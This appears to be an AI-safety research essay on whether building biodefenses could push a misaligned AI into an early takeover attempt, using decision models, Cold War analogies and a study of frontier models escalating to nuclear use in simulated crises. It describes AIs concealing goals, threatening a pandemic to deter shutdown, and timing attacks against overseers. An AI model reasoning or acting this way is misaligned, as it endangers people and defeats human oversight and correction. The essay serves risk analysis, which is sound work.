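Greenblatt gives three main reasons an AI might move early. It may worry about other AIs. It may fear that people will get organised, either because AIs have done enough useful safety work for them or because something has frightened them into a strong response. Or it may be impatient and prefer a decent chance of reaching the stars now to a better chance later.

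The prospect of being replaced is probably the most pressing of these reasons. AI companies release new models every few months, while refitting a country's buildings to clean their air takes years. A system that expects to be replaced within months has no reason to consider how clean office air will be in ten years.

### A model with two periods

An invented model shows how replacement and hardening combine. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

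If the system attacks now, it succeeds with probability *p*₀. If it waits, there is a probability *s* that it is still in place later with its goal intact, and an attack at that point succeeds with probability *p*₁. Takeover is worth 1 to the system, and every other outcome is worth nothing. It acts now if

*p*₀ > *s* × *p*₁

Suppose *p*₀ is 0.1 and *s* is 0.4. Without hardening, *p*₁ is 0.5, so waiting gives the system a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of takeover, and it waits. If hardening will cut *p*₁ to 0.2, waiting gives it only a 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 chance, which is less than *p*₀, so it attacks now.

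| | Chance of an attempt | Chance of a takeover | Chance of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening, system waits | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hardening, system attacks now | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hardening, system waits anyway | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Hardening makes an attempt certain but halves the chance of a takeover. The last row shows what would happen if the system didn't know about the hardening, or didn't believe in it. People do best in that case as long as a takeover is worse than a failed attempt.

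The system attacks early even though its chance of success would double, from 0.1 to 0.2, if it waited and survived. Hardening can therefore trigger an early attack just by making waiting a little less attractive to a system that already doubts it will survive.

When hardening causes an early attack, the new respirators protect nobody, because the attack comes before they arrive. The chance of a takeover falls only because the system attacks while it is weaker. The example therefore differs from one in which a half-built defense is already saving lives when the attack comes.

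Like the declining country in Powell's model, the system compares fighting now with fighting later, though here fighting destroys none of the prize. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a related choice, in which an AI may confront people before they shut it down. The AI loses something by confronting them but always succeeds. Assuming certain success suits a very powerful system, but it means biodefenses can't lower the AI's odds.

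### When hardening changes the decision

With these numbers, hardening causes an early attack only if *s* is between 0.2 and 0.5. Below 0.2, the system attacks now with or without hardening, because it is unlikely to get another chance. Above 0.5, it waits in both cases, and hardening makes its later attack less likely to succeed. If *s* is 0.6, for example, hardening lowers the chance of a takeover from 0.3 to 0.12 without making an attempt more likely.

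Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of lasting each half-year with its goal intact. Its chance of lasting two years is about 41 percent, which is inside the range, so a defense due then could make it attack early. But its chance of lasting five years is only about 11 percent, so it would already prefer to attack now, and a defense due in five years wouldn't change its decision.

The dispute over Larsen's estimate also affects whether the system would wait. If replacement were certain and the system could succeed only through its successors, *s* would be about 0.4 by his odds, since the successors would share its goals or make a deal with it in two cases out of five. If AIs could solve this problem 60 percent of the time, *s* would be 0.6 and the system would wait even with hardening.

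The model also assumes that hardening has no effect until later. In practice, the first deliveries of equipment would lower *p*₀ as well. If they cut *p*₀ from 0.1 to 0.07, the system would go back to waiting, because waiting still gives it 0.08. If hardening reduced both chances by the same proportion, it wouldn't affect the timing. The riskiest defense is therefore one that people have announced and funded but barely begun to install.

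### How bad a failed attempt would have to be

Let a takeover count as a loss of 1 and a failed attempt as a loss of *f*. When *s* is 0.4, people expect to lose 0.2 + 0.2*f* without hardening and 0.1 + 0.9*f* with it. Hardening does net harm if

0.1 + 0.9*f* > 0.2 + 0.2*f*

which means that *f* is greater than 1/7.

If a takeover killed all 8 billion people and only their deaths counted, a failed attempt would have to kill more than about 1.1 billion people on average for hardening to do net harm. The threshold would be far higher if the loss of all future generations also counted. But a takeover might leave many people alive, and *f* would then reach one seventh with fewer deaths. *f* could be close to zero if people usually caught early attempts before they did any harm.

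Nobody planning biodefenses would know *s*. If every value from 0 to 1 were equally likely, hardening would raise the chance of an attempt from 0.68 to about 0.88 and cut the chance of a takeover from 0.26 to about 0.13. It would then do net harm only if a failed attempt were more than about two fifths as bad as a takeover. The threshold is higher because this average includes systems that would attack at the same time with or without hardening, and hardening does no harm in those cases.

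These calculations leave out the chance that the replacement model is also misaligned, so they make waiting look safer for people than it is.

### The option of never attacking

So far the system can choose only when to attack. Suppose that, if it is still in place later, it can also remain peaceful and get something it values at *v*. It will attack later only if *p*₁ is greater than *v*.

If *v* is 0.3 and there is no hardening, the system still waits and attacks later, because a later attack is worth 0.5. With hardening, a later attack is worth only 0.2, so the system would rather stay peaceful. Waiting for that outcome is worth 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, more than the 0.1 it would get from attacking now, so hardening prevents the attack altogether. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens whenever *v* is between 0.25 and 0.5.

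One commenter on Carlsmith's essay expected peaceful alternatives to be worth almost nothing to misaligned AIs, because their values would hardly overlap with people's and promises to share would probably fail. Another pointed out that he shares values with almost no one on Earth, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. That is some evidence that different values need not lead to violence, but it comes from a world where nobody is strong enough to disempower everyone else.

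Carlsmith also says that an AI may dislike a failed takeover more than other bad outcomes. Suppose failure is worse for the system than quiet replacement by a tenth of the value of takeover. An early attack then has an expected value of only 0.01, because it will probably fail. Waiting is worth 0.048 even with hardening, so the system waits. Without the penalty for failure, attacking early was worth 0.1 and waiting 0.08. These values are close enough that a small change in the system's motives could tip the choice either way, and a penalty of about 3.5 percent of the value of takeover would be enough to make it wait.

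### Misjudged odds and rival systems

An AI might overestimate its chances of success. If it believes *p*₀ is 0.1 but the true figure is 0.02, it attacks early and almost always fails. Hardening then does net harm only if a failed attempt is more than about 23 percent as bad as a takeover, compared with 14 percent before. A commenter on Millwood's post thought premature attacks were extremely likely under the usual pessimistic assumptions about AI, mostly because AIs would be overconfident.

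A system might also overestimate the defense, so a government could provoke an early attack just by announcing a program that would do very little. A system that thought the program was a bluff would wait, as it would have without any hardening.

Other AIs could make waiting more dangerous. A system with an *s* of 0.6 would normally wait despite hardening, but suppose it learns that a rival AI with different goals is likely to attack soon. If the rival succeeds, the system loses its chance, and if the rival fails, frightened people may shut down every similar system. If this lowers *s* to 0.4, the system also attacks now. Its motive would be closer to the fear of surprise attack that Schelling studied than to the preventive motive, although the rival might be responding to the hardening.

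Several misaligned AIs might instead wait to act together. *Scheming AIs* describes a model at a second-tier company that expects a general uprising of AIs in a few years and could survive long enough to join it. Such a model has less need to act alone. Hardening might still push the group to act sooner if its members expected the uprising to depend on a pathogen.

### Frontier models in simulated nuclear crises

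Nobody has tested whether a misaligned AI would attack early because of biodefenses. The closest experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, for a total of 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, and it told only the side whose action had changed.

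Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, whoever held more territory at a fixed turn between 12 and 20 would win. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Against the other models, Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with a deadline.

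In one scenario, the models were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that the window for striking first was closing rapidly. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, citing the closing window as a reason. No other model deliberately chose that option in any game. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war, but the accident rule turned it into an all-out attack. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out attack, in a different scenario. Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence, began by sending its forces back to their starting positions, and eventually won.

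This scenario is about preemption, since the enemy is supposedly about to attack. Two others are closer to prevention, because one country is rising and the other declining. Payne reports that in every game in these two scenarios, the models discussed acting before the balance shifted. But GPT-5.2 lost all three of those it played against other models without ever going beyond a limited nuclear strike, so talking about a closing window evidently didn't always lead to an all-out attack.

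The deadlines didn't always produce early attacks either. Half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it. In one, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns before launching a nuclear campaign on the 19th of 20. If a system knows exactly when its chance will disappear, it may do best to wait until just before then. The two-period model can't represent this possibility because it has no dates between its two periods.

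### Why role-play is weak evidence

Payne gave the models their aims. He told one side that its leader was cautious and worried about looking weak, and the other that its leader was cunning, dramatic and willing to take risks. If a model plays such a leader well, that shows it can work out what the leader might do, but not that it has a goal of its own or would risk anything real to achieve it.

The rules and prompts also encouraged escalation. The text of the closing-window scenario stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". In a game about a rising power, Claude justified attacking by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but these would usually have lost it territory, and territory decided the winner.

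Payne replies that Cold War cues can't explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently under the same prompts. That is true, but models could also differ in how they play a role. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. His counts of comeback victories also disagree, with 8 of 21 games in one place and 12, or 35 percent, in another.

The answers may not be stable either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models changed their decisions when someone reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again. Payne ran all his games in English, but in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. A choice that depends on the language a model reasons in is poor evidence that the model has a lasting aim.

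The experiment is more useful as a warning about safety tests. GPT-5.2 looked restrained when it had plenty of time and much less restrained when it was about to lose. A developer that tested a model only without deadlines could miss this change, and might be too confident that the model would stay restrained while people built their defenses.

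## What changes without mutual deterrence

Soviet leaders had reason to fear an American missile defense even if they never meant to attack anyone. Their safety depended on being able to hurt Americans, so protecting American cities would have left Soviet cities more exposed. A country that stockpiles respirators also makes its people harder to hurt, but whether this leaves an AI more exposed depends on what protected the AI before.

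### An AI that holds no threat over people

Suppose a misaligned AI hides its goals and does its work well. Its developers keep it running because it is useful and they suspect nothing. They aren't afraid of what it would do if they switched it off, so its survival doesn't depend on their vulnerability to a pathogen. If the government puts air filters in every school, the developers have no new reason to shut the AI down.

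Biodefenses may deprive an AI of a weapon it was planning to use, which can give it a preventive motive to attack sooner. But this affects only an AI that was already considering an attack. An American missile shield would have weakened the deterrent that protected even a peaceful Soviet government, whereas an AI that doesn't want to take over loses nothing when people buy respirators.

Most misaligned AIs would probably be in this position. An AI with hidden goals has good reason not to threaten anyone, because a threat would reveal that it was dangerous and give people time to look for ways to stop it.

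### An AI that deters its own shutdown

An AI might make a threat anyway if it expected people to switch it off soon. Suppose it convinces its developers that it can start a pandemic and will do so if they try to switch it off. They put the benefit of switching it off at 30 and the expected harm from the pandemic at 80, so they leave it running. Respirators and cleaner air then reduce the expected harm to 20, and they switch it off.

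This AI would be right to see hardening as a danger. It might strike while its threat still worked, or find another threat that respirators couldn't protect against, as the superpowers built more warheads in response to interceptors. People would be tempted to disarm the AI, just as a country with missile defenses is tempted to strike first, because hardening would limit the harm they suffered to a level they could bear.

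The comparison is imperfect even here, because a Soviet first strike would have destroyed some of the missiles aimed at the Soviet Union, while a pandemic doesn't directly stop anyone from switching off a computer. Once the AI had used its pathogen, it would have nothing left to threaten people with, and they would have strong reason to shut it down. An AI that only wanted to survive would therefore gain from attacking early only if the attack also left people unable to shut it down.

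The threat would also need something like a second-strike capability. People would have to believe that the AI could still carry out the threat after they cut its power, and that it would do so even though revenge could no longer save it. The threat would also have to frighten whoever controls the switch. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. A pandemic whose harm to the world is 80 might harm the company much less, so the company might shut the AI down even before the respirators arrived.

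### An AI that needs people

An AI may also refrain from attacking because it needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair its machines. If it killed most of them, its computers would soon stop. This restrains it whether or not people have respirators. Hardening could weaken the restraint slightly, since an attack would harm the AI less if protected workers kept the electricity on, but those workers could also switch the AI off.

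Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might have a use for people long after surpassing them at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its computers. It could do the work better itself by controlling robots, but this would use chips that could be finding primes.

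The argument depends on which resource limits the AI. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy is the limit, the AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Even an AI that wanted to keep some technicians would have no obvious reason to keep eight billion people alive, or to pay those it kept rather than force them to work.

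While an AI still depends on people, though, hardening is safer. An AI that will need people for another five years has little to gain from killing them this year, even if respirators on order will soon make them harder to kill. If the respirators arrive within those five years, people will be protected by the time the AI can do without them. But nobody knows either date, and an AI that overestimated its robots might attack while it still needed people.

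### How large a prize justifies a first strike

A formula from a paper on AI races helps to show how much the threat of retaliation matters. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. For contrast, the paper describes a nuclear standoff in which a country that waits survives and scores zero. A first strike is then worthwhile if the prize is larger than

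(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of attacking.

If *I* is 1, π is 0.5 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102. If *D* is zero, the prize only has to be worth more than 2, so nearly all of the restraint in this example comes from the fear of retaliation.

Tan does not apply the formula to an AI attacking people, and extending it to that case needs some care. Zero now stands for what the AI gets if people quietly replace it, and *D* is any extra harm people could do to an AI they caught attacking them. If the AI already expects deletion, there may be no extra harm. Salib and Goldstein make this point about criminal penalties, which can't deter an AI that expects people to destroy it anyway.

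With *D* at zero, only deterrence by denial remains. If hardening cuts the AI's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 10, rather than 2, to justify an attack. That is still far below 102. To reach 102 by denial alone, people would have to cut the AI's chance to about 0.01, and an AI that valued control of the world at 1,000 would attack even then. Hardening might also raise the cost of attacking. Without retaliation, doubling that cost doubles the prize needed to justify an attack.

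The formula shows that a finished defense makes an attack less attractive. Unlike the two-period model, though, it leaves out timing, so it can't show whether announcing a defense before it is built would lead the AI to attack sooner.

Peace can also be worth something to the AI. If staying peaceful is worth *w*, the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − π) × *D* + *w*) / π. When *w* is 5 and there is no retaliation, the prize must exceed 12 if the AI has an even chance of success, and 60 if hardening has cut that chance to 0.1. The reward for peace accounts for 10 of the 12 and 50 of the 60. Offering an AI something for behaving well therefore discourages an attack more if defenders have also made the attack likely to fail.

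In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could build a "dead hand", a system that would destroy things an AI wanted if it took over. The name comes from a Soviet system designed to launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. A dead hand would reduce what an AI gained from a successful takeover, rather than make a failed attempt worse for it. But it might go off by accident, and an AI capable of takeover might be able to disable it first.

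### Why shared punishment may not deter

Tan's main result is about developers who would all suffer if any one of them released a dangerous system. Each compares releasing its own system with letting a rival release one. The possible catastrophe is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. A developer may therefore release its system even when it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

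Something similar could happen with rival AIs. Suppose two misaligned AIs have different goals, each is sure that the other is about to attack, and people have warned that they will shut down both if either attack fails. Each AI then loses as much from its rival's failure as from its own. With *I* at 1 and π at 0.5, the prize needed to justify attacking first falls from 102 back to 2.

If people wanted to deter such AIs, they would have to give better treatment to an AI that held back than to one that attacked. This would be hard to promise after a frightening attack, especially if the two AIs were built alike.

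The result is weaker when neither rival has committed itself. Tan discusses earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers who have not yet started racing can both hold back if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. AIs that did not already expect each other to attack might be in that position.

### A game in which both sides attack

In the discussion so far, people wait to see what the AI does. Salib and Goldstein also consider what people would do to the AI. They study moderately powerful AIs, which could either win or lose a conflict with people. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An attack by the AI means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals.

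They expect companies to attack in this sense routinely. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent, and the law lets the owner delete the original. They also expect each side to attack with full force, because a limited attack would invite a counterattack. For example, if an AI killed only the chief executive who wanted to shut it down, governments would soon pursue it.

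The table gives their illustrative scores, with the AI's first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to attack whatever the other does. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

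In this game hardening can't provoke an attack, because the AI was going to attack anyway, but it may not prevent one either. Suppose hardening halves what the AI gets from attacking, to 2,500 if people leave it alone and 500 if they try to shut it down. The AI would now prefer not to attack people who leave it alone. But people still do better to shut it down, and once they try, the AI gets 500 if it attacks and nothing if it doesn't. Respirators would still save lives in that conflict.

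Hardening could matter more if people also offered the AI something. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that would ban deleting AIs but still let companies make them work all day. In their example, if the AI obeys, it gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. Both are better off than they would be otherwise, since the AI would get 1,000 by fighting and people would get 3,000 by leaving it alone.

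The bargain fails if people have less to gain from attacking an AI that doesn't resist, say 3,999 instead of 5,000. They would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting, leaving themselves less than 3,000. But if hardening cut what the AI expected from a fight to 400, people could give it 500 and keep 3,499. Salib and Goldstein don't discuss biodefenses, and they doubt that people would keep a promise to give up so much. Still, judging by their numbers, hardening could make a settlement possible by reducing how much people would have to give the AI.

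All of this depends on the scores Salib and Goldstein give each outcome. They assume that attacking is easier than defending, and acknowledge that other scores would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game to escape. They also treat all people as one player and all AIs as another, which leaves out developers who disagree with each other and AIs that might report a plot.

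### Misjudged odds and shifting power

Fearon argues that governments should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war. In theory, his argument applies to AIs too. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines why people and AIs might fail to find such a settlement.

The AI and people might disagree about who would win a war. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 100, and war would destroy 20. If both think the AI has a 40 percent chance of winning, it expects 32 from a war and people expect 48, so many ways of dividing the 100 would leave both better off than fighting. But if the AI thinks its chance is 60 percent and people think it is 20 percent, the AI expects 48 and people expect 64. Those add up to more than 100, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

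Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because the two sides have never fought, and multiple-choice tests don't measure how well an AI would do in a war. People may also be too confident because they have thought of AIs only as tools, and either side might bluff.

Biodefenses could add to the confusion, because people may not know how well filters would work against a pathogen nobody has seen, and the AI may have a different estimate. If a government published the results of realistic tests, it would help the AI see that an attack would probably fail, but it would also reveal gaps in its defenses. If it exaggerated its defenses, it might discourage an attack for a while, or convince the AI that it would soon lose its chance to attack.

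The balance of power may also shift. Goldstein expects AIs to grow stronger, perhaps in sudden jumps, and to help build their own successors. On this view, people are the declining side, so they are the ones with a motive to attack preventively. Hardening could then be stabilizing by slowing people's decline.

Suppose the AIs' chance of winning would rise from 20 percent to 50 percent without hardening, but only to 30 percent with it. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, Powell's condition for war requires a shift of more than 25 points, so people would have a reason to attack only without hardening. Hardening gives the AIs a similar reason only if it more than cancels their growth, for example by cutting their chance from 40 percent to 10 percent. This reasoning treats AIs as a group, though, and a particular AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may still have a reason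 to act quickly.

Some bargains are also hard to strike because they would change the balance of power. In Goldstein's two examples, an AI that is allowed to improve itself even a little becomes stronger, and an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker and has to trust people not to use it. A deal about biodefenses would have the same problem. If people agreed to stop hardening, they would become easier to attack, and the AI could break its side of the deal later.

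### Why an AI may not observe the usual limits

Countries at war have sometimes avoided using gas or bombing cities because the other side could retaliate in kind. Schelling thought they relied on obvious stopping points, such as a river or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein argues that many of these would be missing in a war with AIs, which may have no cities or civilians and may be immune to biological weapons. People couldn't retaliate with a pathogen of their own, so they couldn't offer to hold one back in exchange for the AIs' restraint.

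Goldstein considers creating some symmetry between humans and AIs. People could give AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Or they could publish a list matching each human city with a computer cluster they would destroy if an AI attacked that city. Goldstein adapts the second idea from the physicist Leo Szilard.

A threat to destroy an AI's computers might deter it if it couldn't move its work elsewhere. But the threat would also bring back the Cold War problem of first-strike instability, because people with good biodefenses could destroy the computers with less fear of what the AI would do to their cities. If people established mutual deterrence with AIs, they would have to worry much more about the effect of a partial defense.

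### Looking for a counterpart to the 1972 treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked partly because both countries gave up the same thing and could check on each other by satellite. The closest equivalent would be for people to stop hardening in return for an AI's promise not to attack. The AI could check that people had stopped by reading budgets and counting factories, but people would find it much harder to tell whether the AI was secretly preparing an attack.

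People would gain little by leaving themselves exposed to a pandemic. This would keep a hidden AI's weapon effective without making the AI any safer. It could calm an AI that was threatening a pandemic to prevent its own shutdown, but people would then have to live under that threat indefinitely. A useful bargain would have to give the AI some other reason not to attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a takeover. But courts could enforce small trades, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their example, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

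People could verify these trades by testing the vaccine, and the AI could do so by using the computing time, with a court to settle disputes. None of this would show whether the AI was preparing an attack in the meantime. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a broad right to privacy. They would also deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely.

The arithmetic depends on the relationship lasting. Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that it ends early and say that allowing for discounting would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade has a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, all future trades together are worth only about 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Hardening could help again. If it cut the AI's expected gain from attacking to 2,500, the AI would prefer to trade, though people might still be tempted to attack.

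Trade could also give an AI money and equipment to use against people. And even if trade is worth more than fighting, each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would signal that people intended to cooperate. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence, including a study that found less conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. The Indian cities also differ from the AI case because people expect to replace AIs with newer versions, and neither Hindus nor Muslims expected to replace the other in that way.

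A company could offer an early misaligned AI a narrower deal without waiting for new laws. If the AI admitted to having hidden goals, the company could promise it computing time later, or promise to store a copy of it instead of deleting it. In the two-period example with hardening, an early attack gave the AI a 0.1 chance of takeover. If the AI thought the company had an even chance of keeping its word, the offer would have to be worth more than a fifth as much to it as takeover. If hardening had already cut the chance of an early success to 0.02, the offer would only have to be worth more than a twenty-fifth as much.

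The company could check some confessions, for instance by having engineers look for sabotage the AI described. But an AI with no hidden goals might invent some for the reward. The AI would have more trouble checking whether the company would keep its promise. Salib and Goldstein note that owners can currently break such promises at will, and the AI might no longer be running when the reward was due. The offer might also be a test, since developers often put AIs in invented situations to see what they do. A company could make its promises more credible by publicly keeping small ones and giving an outside trustee control of the stored copy.

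An AI content with a modest reward might accept. One that always wanted more, and valued a whole galaxy twice as much as half of one, would demand a large share. People might also object that compensating AIs for giving up dangerous goals rewards them for having those goals.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a fear similar to the one a missile shield creates. If the United States seems about to gain overwhelming power from AI, other countries may attack to prevent it. The paper examines how the United States could convince them that it would not use that power to threaten their survival.

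One method is to make breaking a promise more damaging, for instance by making the promise publicly and putting the country's reputation at stake. But harm to its reputation may seem minor compared with lasting dominance, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. The next president might also want different things. Patell and Guest therefore also discuss steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to carry out the threat.

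They accept that rivals would be very hard to reassure if they were certain that the United States would gain such power and wanted to use it. But rivals would probably be unsure about both, so partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Other governments could read the promises and watch for changes in American law, but they would have trouble seeing what a secret program was doing.

People could try something similar with an AI that feared they would shut it down once they had enough respirators. Storing a copy where its developers could not delete it would be more convincing than a promise, because they could not reverse it if they changed their minds. The copy would have to stay switched off, or people would have given a dangerous system a safe place to work from. The AI would also still depend on people to tell it that the copy existed, and a developer that controls everything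 the AI sees could fake the evidence.

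## How biodefenses differ from missile interceptors

Cold War strategists worried more about interceptors around cities than about interceptors around missile fields. Defending missiles made retaliation more certain, but a country that defended its cities would suffer less from retaliation and so be less deterred from attacking. Strategists developed this reasoning for rivals who threatened each other's cities, and few misaligned AIs would be in that position. It is therefore a weak reason to consider respirators dangerous, even though they protect people as city interceptors did.

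Respirators would protect the people who would fight back after a biological attack by an AI. Surviving engineers could cut the AI's power, and surviving soldiers could reach its computers. Keeping them alive preserves humanity's ability to respond, much as a concrete silo protects a missile so that it can still be launched after an attack.

| | Interceptors around cities | Cold War shelters and evacuation | Respirators, clean air and early warning |
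|---|---|---|---|
| What they protect | People and industry | People, often leaders and key workers first | People, ideally key workers first |
| Do they help the owner attack? | Yes, by stopping a weakened retaliation | Somewhat, if people take cover before the attack | Not against most AIs, but possibly against another state |
| Can the attacker offset them? | Often, with decoys and more warheads | Partly, by aiming at evacuees | Not easily, though it may turn to another weapon |
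| Can outsiders see progress? | Yes, but not how well they would work | Evacuation is obvious, stocked shelters less so | Purchases are often public, but readiness is hard to judge |
| What else do they help with? | Accidental launches and small arsenals | Some natural disasters | Natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and human attackers |

### What an attacker can offset

Andrew Snyder-Beattie was running the biosecurity program at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, when Wiblin interviewed him in August 2025. He said people mean different things when they claim that biology favors the attacker, and he agrees if they mean that attacking costs less than defending. A defender would do terribly if judged by the cost-exchange ratio. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population, far more than he thinks an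 attack would cost.

They might instead mean that a determined defender would fail however much they spent. That was true of nuclear weapons before missile defense, but Snyder-Beattie doubts that it is true of pathogens. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. An attacker infects the first person, who may be beyond help, but the defender can build a wall and save the others. A pathogen can't get through a wall, and a good filter stops it whatever disease it causes. An attacker could overwhelm Nike-X by adding warheads, but filters have no obvious equivalent weakness.

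This strength is also a drawback, because a rival that can't cheaply overcome a defense has more reason to act before the defense exists. The same would have been true of a missile defense that passed Nitze's cost test. An AI could also give up on pathogens and try something else, in which case the filters would have neither provoked an attack nor prevented one.

### Shelters and evacuation

Respirators resemble civil defense more than they resemble Nike-X. Civil defense was meant to keep people alive with shelters, stored food and evacuation plans, not to destroy missiles. The Soviet Union took it much more seriously than the United States did, and in 1978 the Carter administration reviewed whether the difference mattered.

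*Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff* summarized what most of the agencies involved had agreed. If a major nuclear war broke out in the mid-1980s, 35 to 65 percent of Americans would survive its immediate effects under existing plans, and 60 to 90 percent would with a proper evacuation plan. Nobody could say how many would still be alive a year later. At the midpoints of these ranges, the evacuation plan would mean about 55 million more initial survivors. It would cost an extra $925 million over five years, or about $17 per additional survivor.

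The Soviet Union could have offset some of this by aiming at the evacuees. CIA's *(SANITIZED) CIVIL DEFENSE OVERVIEW REPORT SUMMARY* (2007), a declassified copy of the review's findings, puts American survival at 50 to 70 percent in that case, compared with 25 to 40 percent if people stayed in the cities and the Soviet Union aimed at them there. Evacuation would therefore have helped even if the Soviet Union had targeted the evacuees.

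The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was more pessimistic. It estimated that an evacuation might hold Soviet deaths to between 25 and 35 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. But if the United States fired its reserve weapons at the evacuees and set them off at ground level, the agency estimated that 70 to 85 million might die.

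### Why critics called civil defense destabilizing

Some critics of civil defense thought that only a country planning to start a war would try so hard to survive one. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) rejects this view. It also describes the critics' prediction that, in a crisis, each side would want to fire before the other finished its preparations, while its own missiles could still do the most damage. The argument about half-built biodefenses is nearly the same, with a pathogen in place of missiles.

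Other critics thought shelters would do little good but might convince leaders otherwise. According to Huntington's summary, these critics feared that leaders who believed they could limit the damage would take greater risks. On this view, exaggerated claims about civil defense could be more dangerous than the program itself.

Evacuation caused particular concern. At a meeting on 3 August 1978, CIA director Stansfield Turner said that a full seven-day Soviet evacuation would cut expected casualties by about half, and that simple shelters dug by the evacuees could halve them again. But an American strike in the first six to 36 hours could kill slightly more people than if no one had evacuated, though the number would drop rapidly from the second day. *Minutes of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* (Office of the Historian, 1978) also records Defense Secretary Harold Brown saying that American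 forces could reach a high state of alert within 48 hours.

An American planner who wanted to kill as many people as possible would therefore have had a day or so to do it. A government that hands out respirators doesn't create a similar opportunity, because people don't become easier to infect while they wait for one.

An evacuation would also have looked like the start of a war. Officials in the Ford administration noted in 1976 that emptying Soviet cities would put all American strategic forces on full alert, so the Soviet Union could not both surprise the United States and protect its own people (Office of the Historian's *Executive Summary of a Report Prepared by the National Security Study Memorandum*). The congressional analysts thought Soviet leaders might keep people in the cities for fear that an evacuation would raise the risk of an American attack.

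President Reagan's civil defense plan would have spread such fears from one country to the other. The Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of the plan, reported that the plan would move 150 million Americans out of about 400 likely target areas if tensions rose or if the Soviet Union seemed to be evacuating. An evacuation by either country could have set off one by the other, and each would then have seen the other apparently preparing to fight.

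Quieter measures were easier to misread as harmless. If the Soviet Union stocked its shelters and brought in the harvest early, congressional analysts wrote, the United States would notice but might think the Soviets were guarding against an attack rather than planning one (Atomic Archive).

Buying respirators over several years is like stocking shelters, while suddenly delivering 30 million of them to power stations and waterworks is more like evacuating cities. An AI that saw such a delivery, with no outbreak to explain it, might conclude that people had found it out and were about to shut it down. It would then have a motive to strike first, which ordinary stockpiling would not give it. Putting respirators in workplaces well before any crisis would avoid sending this signal.

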